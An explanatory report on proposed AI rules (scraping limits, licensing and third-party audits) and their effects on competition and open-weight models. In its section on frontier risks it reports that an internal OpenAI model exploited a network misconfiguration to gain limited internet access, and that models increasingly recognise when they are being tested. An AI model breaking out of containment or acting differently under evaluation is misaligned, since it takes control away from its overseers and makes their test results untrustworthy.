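# Scraping bans, compute-threshold licensing and mandatory audits: proposals that would restrict open access to AI

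## What the three proposals are and why critics object to them

Lawmakers, researchers and some AI companies have proposed a range of rules for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. Three of these proposals would change who can take part in AI development. Limits on scraping would restrict the automated copying of text and images from web pages to train AI models. Licensing would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing certain models. Mandatory third-party audits would require developers to let an independent body examine the company or its models against a stated standard. Critics object that all three would favor incumbents, the companies that already lead the market, over open-source developers, academics and newcomers.

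### How developers make and release a frontier model

To build an AI model, developers first copy an enormous number of examples from across the internet, clean them, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. A neural network then processes billions or trillions of these examples in a stage called pre-training. When the network makes a mistake, the training software adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. These strengths are numbers called weights, and after training they are, for practical purposes, the model. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence published in February 2026 with guidance from more than 100 independent experts. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

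The usual measure of the size of such a run is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it used, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the Safety Report. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

Pre-training produces a rough "base model." Developers then refine it on narrower sets of examples and reward it for good answers, alternating this post-training with tests until they are satisfied with the results. Before release, they add other software around the model, such as a chat interface or a filter that blocks dangerous requests. A closed developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software query the model. After release,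 it can keep monitoring how people use the model and can update it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them.

Scraping limits apply before any training has happened. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes two points at which licensing could apply. Under a deployment license, which would work roughly like drug approval, a developer could release a model widely only after showing that it meets a set of safety standards. A development license would be required earlier, before the training run. Anderljung and colleagues' reasons for wanting one are that thieves can steal a model before its release and that companies often use models internally long before the public sees them. Conditions for a development license might include security against theft and a risk assessment before each new run.

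Audits take place during testing and can continue after release. The auditor may try to draw out dangerous capabilities from the model. It may also check whether the company has followed its safety framework, the published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Unlike a license, an audit produces a finding rather than a permission, so whether a bad finding stops a release depends on what else the law provides.

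### Three meanings of "open access"

"Openness" in this dispute covers at least three freedoms, and a rule can restrict one without affecting the others. People on both sides talk about them as if they were one thing.

One is the freedom to use web data. A university group, a start-up or a large company can copy public pages and train on them, and closed developers rely on this as much as open ones do. Another is the freedom to train large models without permission. Few organizations can afford to train models at the frontier, but the price of any given level of capability falls over time, so more organizations can afford to reach it.

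The freedom to publish and use weights matters to far more people, because adapting a finished model is cheap. In March 2023, Stanford researchers tried to recreate ChatGPT by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model for less than $600, an example that Anderljung and colleagues cite. Later research suggests that this method falls short of the larger model's abilities. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 derivatives of Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). A hospital or small business can run such a model on its own machines without sending its data to the company that built it.

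In practice, people can have or use one of these freedoms without the others. A company can scrape the whole web and publish nothing. A start-up that never trains a model from scratch may depend entirely on weights that someone else released. A licensing regime could approve a model for sale through an API but refuse permission to publish its weights. AI Frontiers notes that members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills under which only low-risk frontier models could get a license for open release. Slater (2026) points out in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that many proposals assume one company builds a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens downstream. The developer of an open-weight model can't control its distribution or govern its downstream use, so even a large developer may be unable to meet a duty to monitor users or withdraw a faulty model.

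### The risks the rules are meant to reduce

The Safety Report groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as job losses. Licensing and audit proposals mainly target severe risks in the first two groups.

Weapons are the standard example of malicious use. General-purpose models can supply expert-level laboratory instructions and details about pathogens. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice build a biological or chemical weapon. It is hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds novices back. The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. The same skill helps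 defenders patch their systems, and the Safety Report does not settle whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The Safety Report, using evidence from before December 2025, concluded that then-current systems lacked the capabilities for this, though they were improving in relevant areas. Models had also become more likely to recognize when they were being tested, which makes a good test result less reassuring. Smaller failures of containment have since occurred. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited access to the internet, and that the company paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards.

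A developer cannot recall open weights, users can remove their safeguards more easily, and misuse happens on machines that nobody monitors. Open-weight models tend to trail the closed frontier by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The Safety Report also credits them with large research and commercial benefits, especially for people with few resources.

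The usual case for scraping limits rests on copyright and privacy, and the limits are only indirectly connected to weapons or loss of control. Developers can already remove dangerous material when they curate their data, without any limit on what they copy.

### Where the dispute began

At a US Senate subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, what rules he would make. Altman proposed a three-part plan (*Senate Hearing 118-037*). A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before deployment, including, for instance, one of whether they could copy themselves out of the developer's control. Independent experts would audit compliance.

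Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which systems the strict rules should cover, but that he preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. He wanted small companies, researchers and open-source developers to be exempt from the strict rules, and he told another senator that the scheme was for future systems rather than those of 2023. Scraping came up only briefly. Altman had endorsed a right to keep one's data out of training, but when Ossoff asked how that would work for data on the open web, he replied that he had meant the things users type into the system.

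The other witnesses disagreed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, backed licensing and wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration applies to drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies. Senator Cory Booker worried that a few corporations would end up in control, a concern people have continued to raise about these proposals. Marcus called this a risk of "technocracy combined with oligarchy." Altman saw dangers in it but also benefits, since the authorities would have fewer leading companies to watch.

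*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers, though a note says that listing an author does not imply endorsement by their employer. The paper based its argument on three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is widely used, and capabilities spread quickly. It argued that voluntary standards would probably not be enough. It was more cautious about licensing than Altman's exchanges with the senators might suggest. It considered licensing warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and warned that licensing could overburden developers if governments applied it to the AI systems of the time.

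Much of the early criticism concerned the motives of the proposals' supporters. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen warned of a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" whose chief executives would profit from regulatory barriers (Fortune, September 2023). That autumn, in a post quoted by Futurism, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic by name of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. In *Keep Open Source Free!*, Ng (2023) urged governments not to pass rules that stifle open-source development. The critics had interests too, since Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups and Meta was then the best-known American publisher of open weights.

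*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, raised a more technical objection. It argues that malicious actors would ignore a licensing rule, so a government would have to watch data centers for large training runs. But training costs keep falling. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 44, and by the newsletter's estimate, a developer could train Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of 2023, for under $1 million. More and more people could therefore afford to train a model to any fixed level of capability. Licensing would delay this by "a few years" at most, and it would make the industry more concentrated.

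Positions have since shifted. When Altman testified before the Senate again in May 2025, he stressed innovation, and Fortune (2025) described his testimony as "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance. Meta has suggested that it may keep its most advanced models closed.

### The charge of entrenchment and the answer to it

Entrenchment is a lasting advantage that a rule gives to incumbents over present or future rivals. Critics argue that a license application or an audit costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one, and so burdens the small one more. Closed developers can also comply more easily, because they keep custody of their models and can show a regulator how they control them. These developers have the staff to help write the standards, which then tend to reflect closed-source practice. Once the rules have reduced competition, everyone else must rent AI from a few firms on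 those firms' terms, a condition that AI Frontiers calls "digital feudalism." The firms that hold licenses also gain influence over the next round of rules, because they can dismiss critics as outsiders who lack expertise.

Defenders reply that a well-drawn rule would not affect most of the people critics worry about. A high enough threshold would cover only companies that already spend enormous sums on training, and would exempt academics, start-ups and most open-source projects. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can increase the power of incumbents. They want governments to counter this with subsidies for smaller organizations, a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, and "cooling off" periods before regulators can work for the companies they oversaw. They point out that aviation, banking and drug manufacturing all require government permission because the activity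 is dangerous. Defenders also argue that frontier training is so expensive that it concentrates the industry even without licensing.

The two sides are closest on audits. The AI Frontiers commentary opposes licensing but would accept compulsory third-party evaluation before release if necessary, with findings sent to bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, also favors giving independent evaluators real access to the laboratories.

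States have so far legislated faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, listed as H.R. 9925 in Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), is still a bill. Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which Hashim judges much weaker in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026). The company has said it will revise the draft after criticism from safety advocates, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

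| Measure | What it restricts | Usual trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping limits | Copying web pages for use as training data | An objection by the site operator or rights holder, or the presence of personal data; no compute threshold | Mixed: site operators block crawlers in practice, EU copyright law lets rights holders opt out, and a general ban is only a proposal |
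| Licensing | Training or releasing a model without prior government permission | A compute threshold or a list of dangerous capabilities | Proposal: no US statute requires a license to train or release a model |
| Mandatory third-party audits | Developing frontier models without outside examination | A compute threshold, often together with a revenue line | Law in Illinois, with audits from 2028; elsewhere in the United States, voluntary practice or proposal |

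## How limits on web scraping would work

A crawler is a program that requests web pages in bulk. It starts from a list of addresses, fetches each page, saves a copy and adds the page's links to the list. Search engines have built their indexes this way since the 1990s, and AI developers use the same method to gather much of their training text.

Suppose a newspaper in Buffalo, New York, publishes an investigation of a local landlord on its public website. The article quotes a tenant by name. A small start-up wants to train a language model on the article and millions of other pages. The rules below differ in what they let the start-up do and how the newspaper can respond.

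### Robots.txt, blocking and charging

When the start-up's crawler requests the article, it sends a user-agent string, a short line of text that names the software making the request. OpenAI's training crawler sends the name GPTBot, while a browser sends a name such as Firefox. An operator can program its crawler to send any name.

A newspaper that objects to crawling usually says so in robots.txt, a file at a standard address on its site. The file lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each should avoid. With the two lines "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /", a site asks OpenAI's training crawler to stay out altogether. Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed the convention in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, published a formal specification, RFC 9309, in 2022. The specification states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization."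 A crawler obeys the file only if its operator has programmed it to; otherwise the server sends the page as usual. In the publisher Ziff Davis's copyright suit against OpenAI, a federal judge in New York compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass.

Site owners who want to do more than post a notice can block particular crawlers or internet addresses, set a test that browsers pass and simple bots fail, or put articles behind a login. They can also charge for access. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It also introduced "pay per crawl," in which the server sends a crawler a price and releases the page only if the crawler's operator agrees to pay. *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that some publishers have instead added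 search-only contracts to their terms and conditions and hope to invoice for each article scraped.

Blocking crawlers by name works only if their operators identify them truthfully. Some operators disguise their scrapers as human visitors, and others label them as Google's crawler, which most sites let in because they want to appear in search results. Tobitt cites a report in which Fastly, a cloud network company, says that bots account for 49% of website traffic and that 99% of bot traffic is unwanted or unverifiable. Fastly sells tools for managing bots, and "unverifiable" includes harmless crawlers whose operators have never proved who they are, so the 99% figure is a poor measure of how much scraping is deceptive.

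### What copyright law already allows

It is unclear whether US law allows the start-up to copy the article. The article is under copyright, so the start-up would have to rely on fair use, a defense that excuses some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original.

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books by training AI models on them. Judge William Alsup found Anthropic's training highly transformative, but held that the company had no right to keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic later settled that claim. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta largely because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their market, and he warned that training without permission would often be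 illegal. The rulings therefore protect a start-up less than the outcomes suggest, since a newspaper with good evidence of lost sales might win before Chhabria.

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for a publisher against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a rival search tool. The court held that this was not fair use. But it distinguished the tool from generative AI, as The Rio Times notes in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026), so the ruling doesn't settle whether training generative AI on copyrighted text is fair use. ROSS also competed directly with Westlaw, while a general-purpose chatbot competes less plainly with the publishers whose text it uses. And the decision binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. The suits that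 The New York Times and other publishers have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft are in New York, and they were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (November 2026).

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. For material on the web, the standard way to reserve it is a machine-readable notice. Article 3 gives research organizations and cultural institutions, such as libraries, a separate exception for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out of it.

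The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for detecting and respecting these reservations. Developers that sign the accompanying code of practice commit to following robots.txt. The file can therefore have legal consequences in Europe, although it isn't legally binding by itself. If the Buffalo newspaper has reserved its rights, a start-up in Berlin must leave the article out of its training data, but a university laboratory there may still copy it for research.

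### Making crawlers identify themselves

The mildest proposals would leave copyright law unchanged and require crawlers to identify themselves accurately. New York's legislature passed the first of these, the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, on June 5, 2026. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9934A* (2026) defines a crawler as any software that "retrieves, scans, indexes, scrapes or otherwise accesses" a website, including an AI agent that visits on a person's behalf.

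The bill protects only news sources. According to Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026) in *Web Scraping Digest*, an outlet must meet four conditions: inform the public in a way comparable to traditional journalism, spend substantially on original content, publish at least monthly with a process for correcting errors, and have at least 1,000 monthly users in New York. The Buffalo newspaper would qualify, and so would a London newspaper with enough New York readers.

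Before or during its visit, the start-up's crawler would have to send an accurate user-agent string naming the software, its version and the company behind it. The start-up would also have to disclose every use it could make of the content, in a format the newspaper can read. Martinez and colleagues doubt that all of this can fit in a user-agent string. A crawler that fails to make these disclosures is a "stealth crawler," and the bill forbids anyone to deploy one in a way that would damage, impair or burden a news source or otherwise cause it economic harm.

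The bill provides no test for "economic harm," and its reach depends heavily on what that term covers. Nearly every undisclosed training crawl would break the law if lost readers or lost license fees count as harm. But if only technical damage and direct costs count, a slow and careful stealth crawler might stay within the law, because a single request for a single article puts no strain on a server.

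Only the state attorney general could sue under the bill. The office could seek a court order to stop the crawling and civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, though the bill does not specify whether a violation means one crawl or one day of crawling. Tobitt reported that news organizations could also recover damages, but the summary of the amended bill in Clark Hill's *New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers* (2026) mentions no such right. Before filing any lawsuit, a newspaper could subpoena a service provider to identify the operator of a suspected stealth crawler. Martinez and colleagues find no apparent limit on how the newspaper may use the name, so it could send a warning letter or bring a copyright claim.

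It is unclear whether Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the bill, S9934A. It was still awaiting her signature on October 13, 2026, when Martinez and colleagues published their summary. On November 4, she had yet to decide on 388 of the 759 bills the legislature passed that year, according to NYPIRG's *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026). By November 23 she had signed 40 more and vetoed 21 (Clark, *Full list*, 2026), but there is no confirmation that S9934A was among them. She has until the end of the year to act on bills passed in June, and in some cases until early February, according to Lewis and Lisa's *The bills to watch in the last week of session in Albany* (2026).

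The wording could change even if Hochul signs the bill, because New York governors often agree to sign on condition that lawmakers amend a bill, and Clark Hill expected such changes here. The act would take effect 180 days after signature, so if she signs it in December 2026, nobody will have to comply before June 2027. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* (2026) is therefore premature, and it makes the bill sound stricter than it is. The bill does not stop the start-up from copying the newspaper's article if the start-up identifies its crawler, states that it is collecting training data, and the newspaper's server still lets the crawler in.

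The bill would help publishers by making their other defenses work, because once they know which crawler is visiting, they can block it or set a price for access. News/Media Alliance's *First in the Nation Legislation* also stresses the load on local newspapers and broadcasters, which can face millions of bot visits a day. Disclosure would ease that load only indirectly, since a crawler that identifies itself can still overload a server.

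The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organization, has asked Hochul to veto the bill. Along with other civil society organizations, it argues that the bill targets anonymity when the technical problem is overaggressive crawling, and that anonymous crawling supports valuable research. For example, The Markup, a nonprofit news site, used crawlers that identified themselves as Firefox to show that Amazon ranked its own brands above competitors with higher ratings. ProPublica simulated an ordinary Amazon customer to show that the site steered shoppers toward more expensive products.

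Amazon's shop is not a news source, however, so New York's bill would not have applied to either investigation. The examples are a stronger argument against the federal bill, the *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), H.R. 9915, which covers websites of every kind. Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced it on July 23, 2026. According to *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (Brown, 2026), the bill would forbid deploying a stealth bot in a way reasonably likely to burden a site's "technical or commercial operation." It would separately forbid disguising a bot as a human user in connection with a generative AI model or service.

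A retailer could argue that an unflattering investigation burdens its commercial operation. Brown lists others who may have good reasons to keep a bot anonymous, including security researchers, archives and lawyers gathering evidence. Daly and Noble (2026) oppose the federal bill on EFF's behalf in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn't Target Bad Bots*, but they accept that aggressive bots can slow websites or take them offline and that the problem is growing.

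The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the federal bill through civil penalties, according to Ripon Advance's *Lee’s bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots*. The fines could reach $53,000 per violation, according to Stan's *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress* (2026). On September 23 the bill was still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján have since introduced a Senate version with support from 131 organizations, according to Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill* (2026).

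Britain has a similar proposal, the Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill. Damian Hinds, a Conservative member of Parliament, is working on it with the News Media Association, a publishers' trade body. The bill would require anyone who runs a bot that takes content or data from a website to disclose who they are and how they will use the material. It would protect online retailers as well as newspapers. When Hinds described the bill in June 2026, he did not say who would enforce it or what the penalty would be. Tobitt thinks it is unlikely to become law unless the government backs it.

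### Opening training records to copyright holders

The Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act is meant for cases such as a newspaper suspecting that a developer copied its article years ago. Disclosure at the time of scraping does not help that newspaper. Senator Peter Welch reintroduced the bill on July 24, 2025, and Representatives Madeleine Dean and Nathaniel Moran introduced a House version on January 22, 2026.

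Under the House bill, the Buffalo newspaper would certify a good-faith belief that the start-up had trained on its work. A federal district court clerk would then issue a subpoena for the training records without a judge first reviewing the request. To get those records today, the newspaper would generally have to sue and reach the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. In a commentary for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Chen compares the procedure to the subpoenas that copyright holders already use to identify suspected online pirates. Under Welch's version, a developer that ignored the subpoena would face a legal presumption that it had copied the work, which it could try to rebut. The bill also provides for sanctions against people who make requests in bad faith.

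The start-up could still train on the article and claim fair use, but it would have new paperwork. Chen expects developers to need a complete, traceable record of their data from collection through cleaning and annotation to training. This would be hard for anyone who starts from a large public collection of web text, because the people who assembled it may have kept no such record. Developers also worry about revealing trade secrets, since how they choose and prepare data is part of what distinguishes one model from another.

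Copyright holders would gain bargaining power, because proof of use makes it easier to demand a license. Chen thinks collecting societies, which license large catalogs for many owners, could then offer blanket licenses for training. The prospects for enactment are less hopeful, according to the commentary, because an administration that has made deregulation the center of its AI policy might veto the measure.

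### Requiring payment

The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade group of more than 700 media companies, brands, agencies and technology firms, wants a law requiring AI developers to pay for the content they take. On February 2, 2026, it released a draft called the AI Accountability for Publishers Act (IAB, 2026). The draft is based on unjust enrichment, the legal principle that a person who gains at someone else's expense should not keep the gain without paying for it.

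An unjust enrichment claim depends on whether the copier benefited unfairly, whereas fair use in copyright law depends largely on what the copier did with the work and whether this hurt the market for it. Publishers would need a federal statute to rely on such claims, because American courts often dismiss state-law unjust enrichment claims over copied text on the ground that federal copyright law already governs the copying.

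Under such a law the Buffalo newspaper could ask the start-up for money, but the right amount is hard to work out. One article among millions of pages adds almost nothing measurable to a model, but news articles together may add a good deal. The amount would therefore depend on whether courts valued the article alone or as part of the collection. The bureau's announcement gives no rate or penalty, though its chief executive, David Cohen, called for "proper penalties" in a speech that day, as reported in Axios' *Ad lobby seeks law to protect publishers from AI scraping*. The draft had no sponsor in Congress at that point, which makes it the least advanced of the American proposals.

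### Requiring consent in advance

The strictest proposals would make developers get permission before they train. They differ greatly in how much they cover.

The AI CONSENT Act, which Luján and Welch introduced in 2024, would have required online platforms to tell consumers of any plan to train AI on their personal data and to obtain their express, informed consent. The FTC would have written the detailed rules and could have treated noncompliance as an unfair or deceptive practice, according to the Office of Senator Ben Ray Luján's *Luján, Welch Introduce Bill to Require Online Platforms Receive Consumers’ Consent*. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. It would mainly have affected platforms that hold data about their own users. The Buffalo newspaper, for instance, would have had to ask its subscribers before training a model on their reading habits. Most of the text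 of the investigation is not personal data, although the tenant's name and story are.

On July 21, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which goes much further. National Law Review's *Senators Introduce Legislation to Curb Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025) explains that the bill would let individuals sue a company that used their "covered data" without express prior consent. On the broadest reading, covered data includes names and other identifying information, device and location data, browsing history, and copyrighted works, registered or unregistered. Currently, the owner of an American work must register it before suing for infringement.

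Consent would require a clear, affirmative act in advance, so publishing something on an open web page would not count. A successful plaintiff could recover actual damages, three times the defendant's profits or $1,000, as well as punitive damages and legal fees, and could get a court order to stop the use. Companies could not use arbitration clauses to keep these claims out of court or to block class actions.

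Fair use would no longer protect the start-up, because it is a defense to copyright infringement, and using the article without the required consent would be a separate wrong. The start-up would need permission from whoever holds the rights to the article. On a broad reading, it would also need permission from the tenant and the landlord, and a landlord under investigation is unlikely to agree. Even a newspaper that wanted to license its archive could not consent for everyone named in it.

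If a million people joined a class action and a court awarded each of them $1,000, the awards would total $1 billion before punitive damages. In August 2025 the bill was with the Senate Judiciary Committee, and National Law Review reported that there was no indication whether the committee would take it up. Like the TRAIN Act and the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, it will lapse on January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

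### Which proposals amount to a ban

| Rule | Could the start-up train on the article without the newspaper's consent? | Who could act against a violation |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright law today | Perhaps, if a court finds fair use | The copyright owner |
| EU opt-out | Yes, unless the newspaper has reserved its rights | The copyright owner; EU authorities for the AI Act's duties |
| Crawler disclosure (New York and federal bills) | Yes, if the crawler identifies itself and the site lets it in | The state attorney general; the FTC |
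| TRAIN Act | Yes, but the newspaper could demand the records | The copyright owner, by subpoena |
| Unjust-enrichment draft | Yes, if it pays | Presumably the publisher |
| AI CONSENT Act | Mostly yes; the bill covers personal data only | The FTC |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No | Any individual whose data or work the start-up used |

Only the Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes close to banning training on open web data. It would require consent, and nobody can get advance permission from everyone whose name or writing appears on millions of pages. A developer could still train on material it owned, licensed collections with the necessary consents, and out-of-copyright works that contained no personal data. The disclosure bills would ban scraping with disguised crawlers, and New York's would do so only where the crawler causes harm. A payment rule could shut out developers that can't afford to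 pay, but the material would remain available to those that can.

None of these proposals sets a compute threshold or a capability test, so a graduate student training a small model to detect local dialects would face the same duty as a company training a frontier model. In New York's bill, an "operator" can be an individual or a business, and Martinez and colleagues find no express exemption for nonprofits. Lawmakers can write such exemptions, as the EU did for research.

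Some requirements would be much harder to meet than others. A small developer could set an accurate user-agent string with almost no effort and write a page describing the crawler's purpose in an afternoon. Keeping the records needed to answer a subpoena would be harder for a laboratory with no legal staff, and having to pay for content or defend a class action could end a small project.

Many academics use archives such as Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free collection of billions of web pages, instead of running their own crawlers. The archive's operator would then have to make the disclosures. New York's bill would require these to cover every way anyone could use the content, which the operator of an archive open to everyone can't know in advance.

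## What scraping limits do to competition and to frontier risk

A law can put the same duty on every developer and still favor incumbents. Suppose Congress required consent for all new scraping from next January. A company that crawled the web in 2022 would keep the models it trained on those pages and, unless the law applied retroactively, the pages themselves. It could also pay for new material and train on whatever its own users upload. A start-up founded in February would have none of these advantages.

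### Old data, licenses and user content

Old data probably gives incumbents the least advantage over newcomers, because much of it is public. C4, a widely used collection of cleaned web text, comes from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, and anyone can download it. Newcomers have more trouble getting text published since 2023, when many sites began to block AI crawlers, or the collections that incumbents built privately. A law that required consent for use as well as for copying, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would, could put even the public archives off limits.

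Licenses are expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times. It covers roughly 480,000 books at about $3,000 each. The payment compensates for past piracy and gives Anthropic no right to future use, so it is a poor guide to the price of a license. But a leading company can afford a payment of that size. Anthropic announced $13 billion in new investment in September 2025, within days of the settlement figure becoming public. The company had also bought and scanned millions of print books, a practice that Judge Alsup ruled lawful but that few start-ups could afford.

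A license usually covers one owner's material. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Reuters put Reddit's agreement with Google at about $60 million a year. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) cites an estimate that paying everyone who wrote a model's training text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars.

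Some incumbents also own the platforms where people publish. Google owns YouTube, whose terms forbid others to scrape it. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of YouTube videos and publishers' pages for AI. The investigation is partly about whether Google has put rival developers at a disadvantage by giving itself privileged access to this material, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025).

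### Google's search crawler

Google places automatically generated summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary search results. Fortune's *Google illegally scraped the web to fix its AI problems* (2025) reports that the Commission is concerned that Google uses publishers' articles for these summaries without paying the publishers or letting them opt out. A control called Google-Extended lets a site refuse some uses of its pages for AI training, but it did not cover the AI features in search. A site that blocked Google's crawler altogether would disappear from Google's search results, as heise's *EU opens proceedings against Google* explains. Blocking OpenAI's training crawler does not have this effect. Google replied that the complaint behind the case "risks stifling innovation" in a competitive market.

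Britain's Competition and Markets Authority imposed its *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) on June 3. It requires Google to give publishers effective control over how generative AI uses their search content. Publishers can now opt out of AI Overviews without losing their search ranking, and Google will extend the controls worldwide, according to Stan's *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (2026). Google told the regulator that it needed nine months to introduce controls for individual pages, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today*.

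In *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), the CMA planned to watch the effect of its first measures for 12 months before deciding whether to act on fair terms for content, including payment. In the United States, the Interactive Advertising Bureau's draft bill would triple the damages against an operator that combines a search bot with a scraping bot. Digiday's *WTF is the IAB's AI Accountability for Publishers Act* says it is safe to assume the provision targets Google.

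Such rules both limit scraping and weaken an incumbent. The objection that scraping limits entrench incumbents is stronger against rules that require every developer to get consent and pay.

### The publishers' case

Publishers and authors argue that free copying already favors the largest AI companies, which take work that other people paid to produce and earn the most from it because they have the most users. "No industry can survive by giving away its goods for free," Michael Hahn, the bureau's general counsel, told Digiday.

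Google search traffic to 2,756 news sites fell 33% worldwide and 38% in the United States in 2025, according to a Reuters Institute report cited in The Current's *The battle between news publishers and AI bots is heating up*. The Current attributes most of the decline to AI Overviews, although some readers may have left search for chatbots or social media. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots for access, found that click-through rates fell significantly in 2025 both for sites with AI licensing deals and for those without.

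The publishers have a good argument about how to divide money between them and AI companies, but it doesn't resolve the concern about competition among AI companies. A payment rule could return money to the Buffalo newspaper and still leave only the richest developers able to train on its archive. The rule would do less harm to newcomers if prices rose with a developer's revenue, or if a collecting society sold a single license covering thousands of publishers.

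### How much of the web has closed

In *Consent in Crisis*, the most detailed audit of sites' restrictions, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind the public training collections C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 largest domains in each collection, about 3,950 after removing overlaps, and added 10,000 chosen at random from those that appear in all three. They then used the Internet Archive's copies to trace each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

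In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in these collections came from sites whose robots.txt files fully barred at least one of the AI or archive crawlers in the study. By April 2024, the share had risen to between 5% and 7%. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and for large news sites it reached nearly 45%. Terms of service restricted crawling for a larger share of the text in C4, 45%. The robots.txt figures overstate how much text any single developer lost, because a site counted as restricted even if it barred only one crawler. The rates for individual crawlers varied widely.

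| Crawler | Share of text from C4's largest domains that barred it, April 2024 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
| Google (AI training) | 9.8% |
| Cohere | 4.9% |
| Meta | 4.1% |
| Internet Archive | 3.2% |
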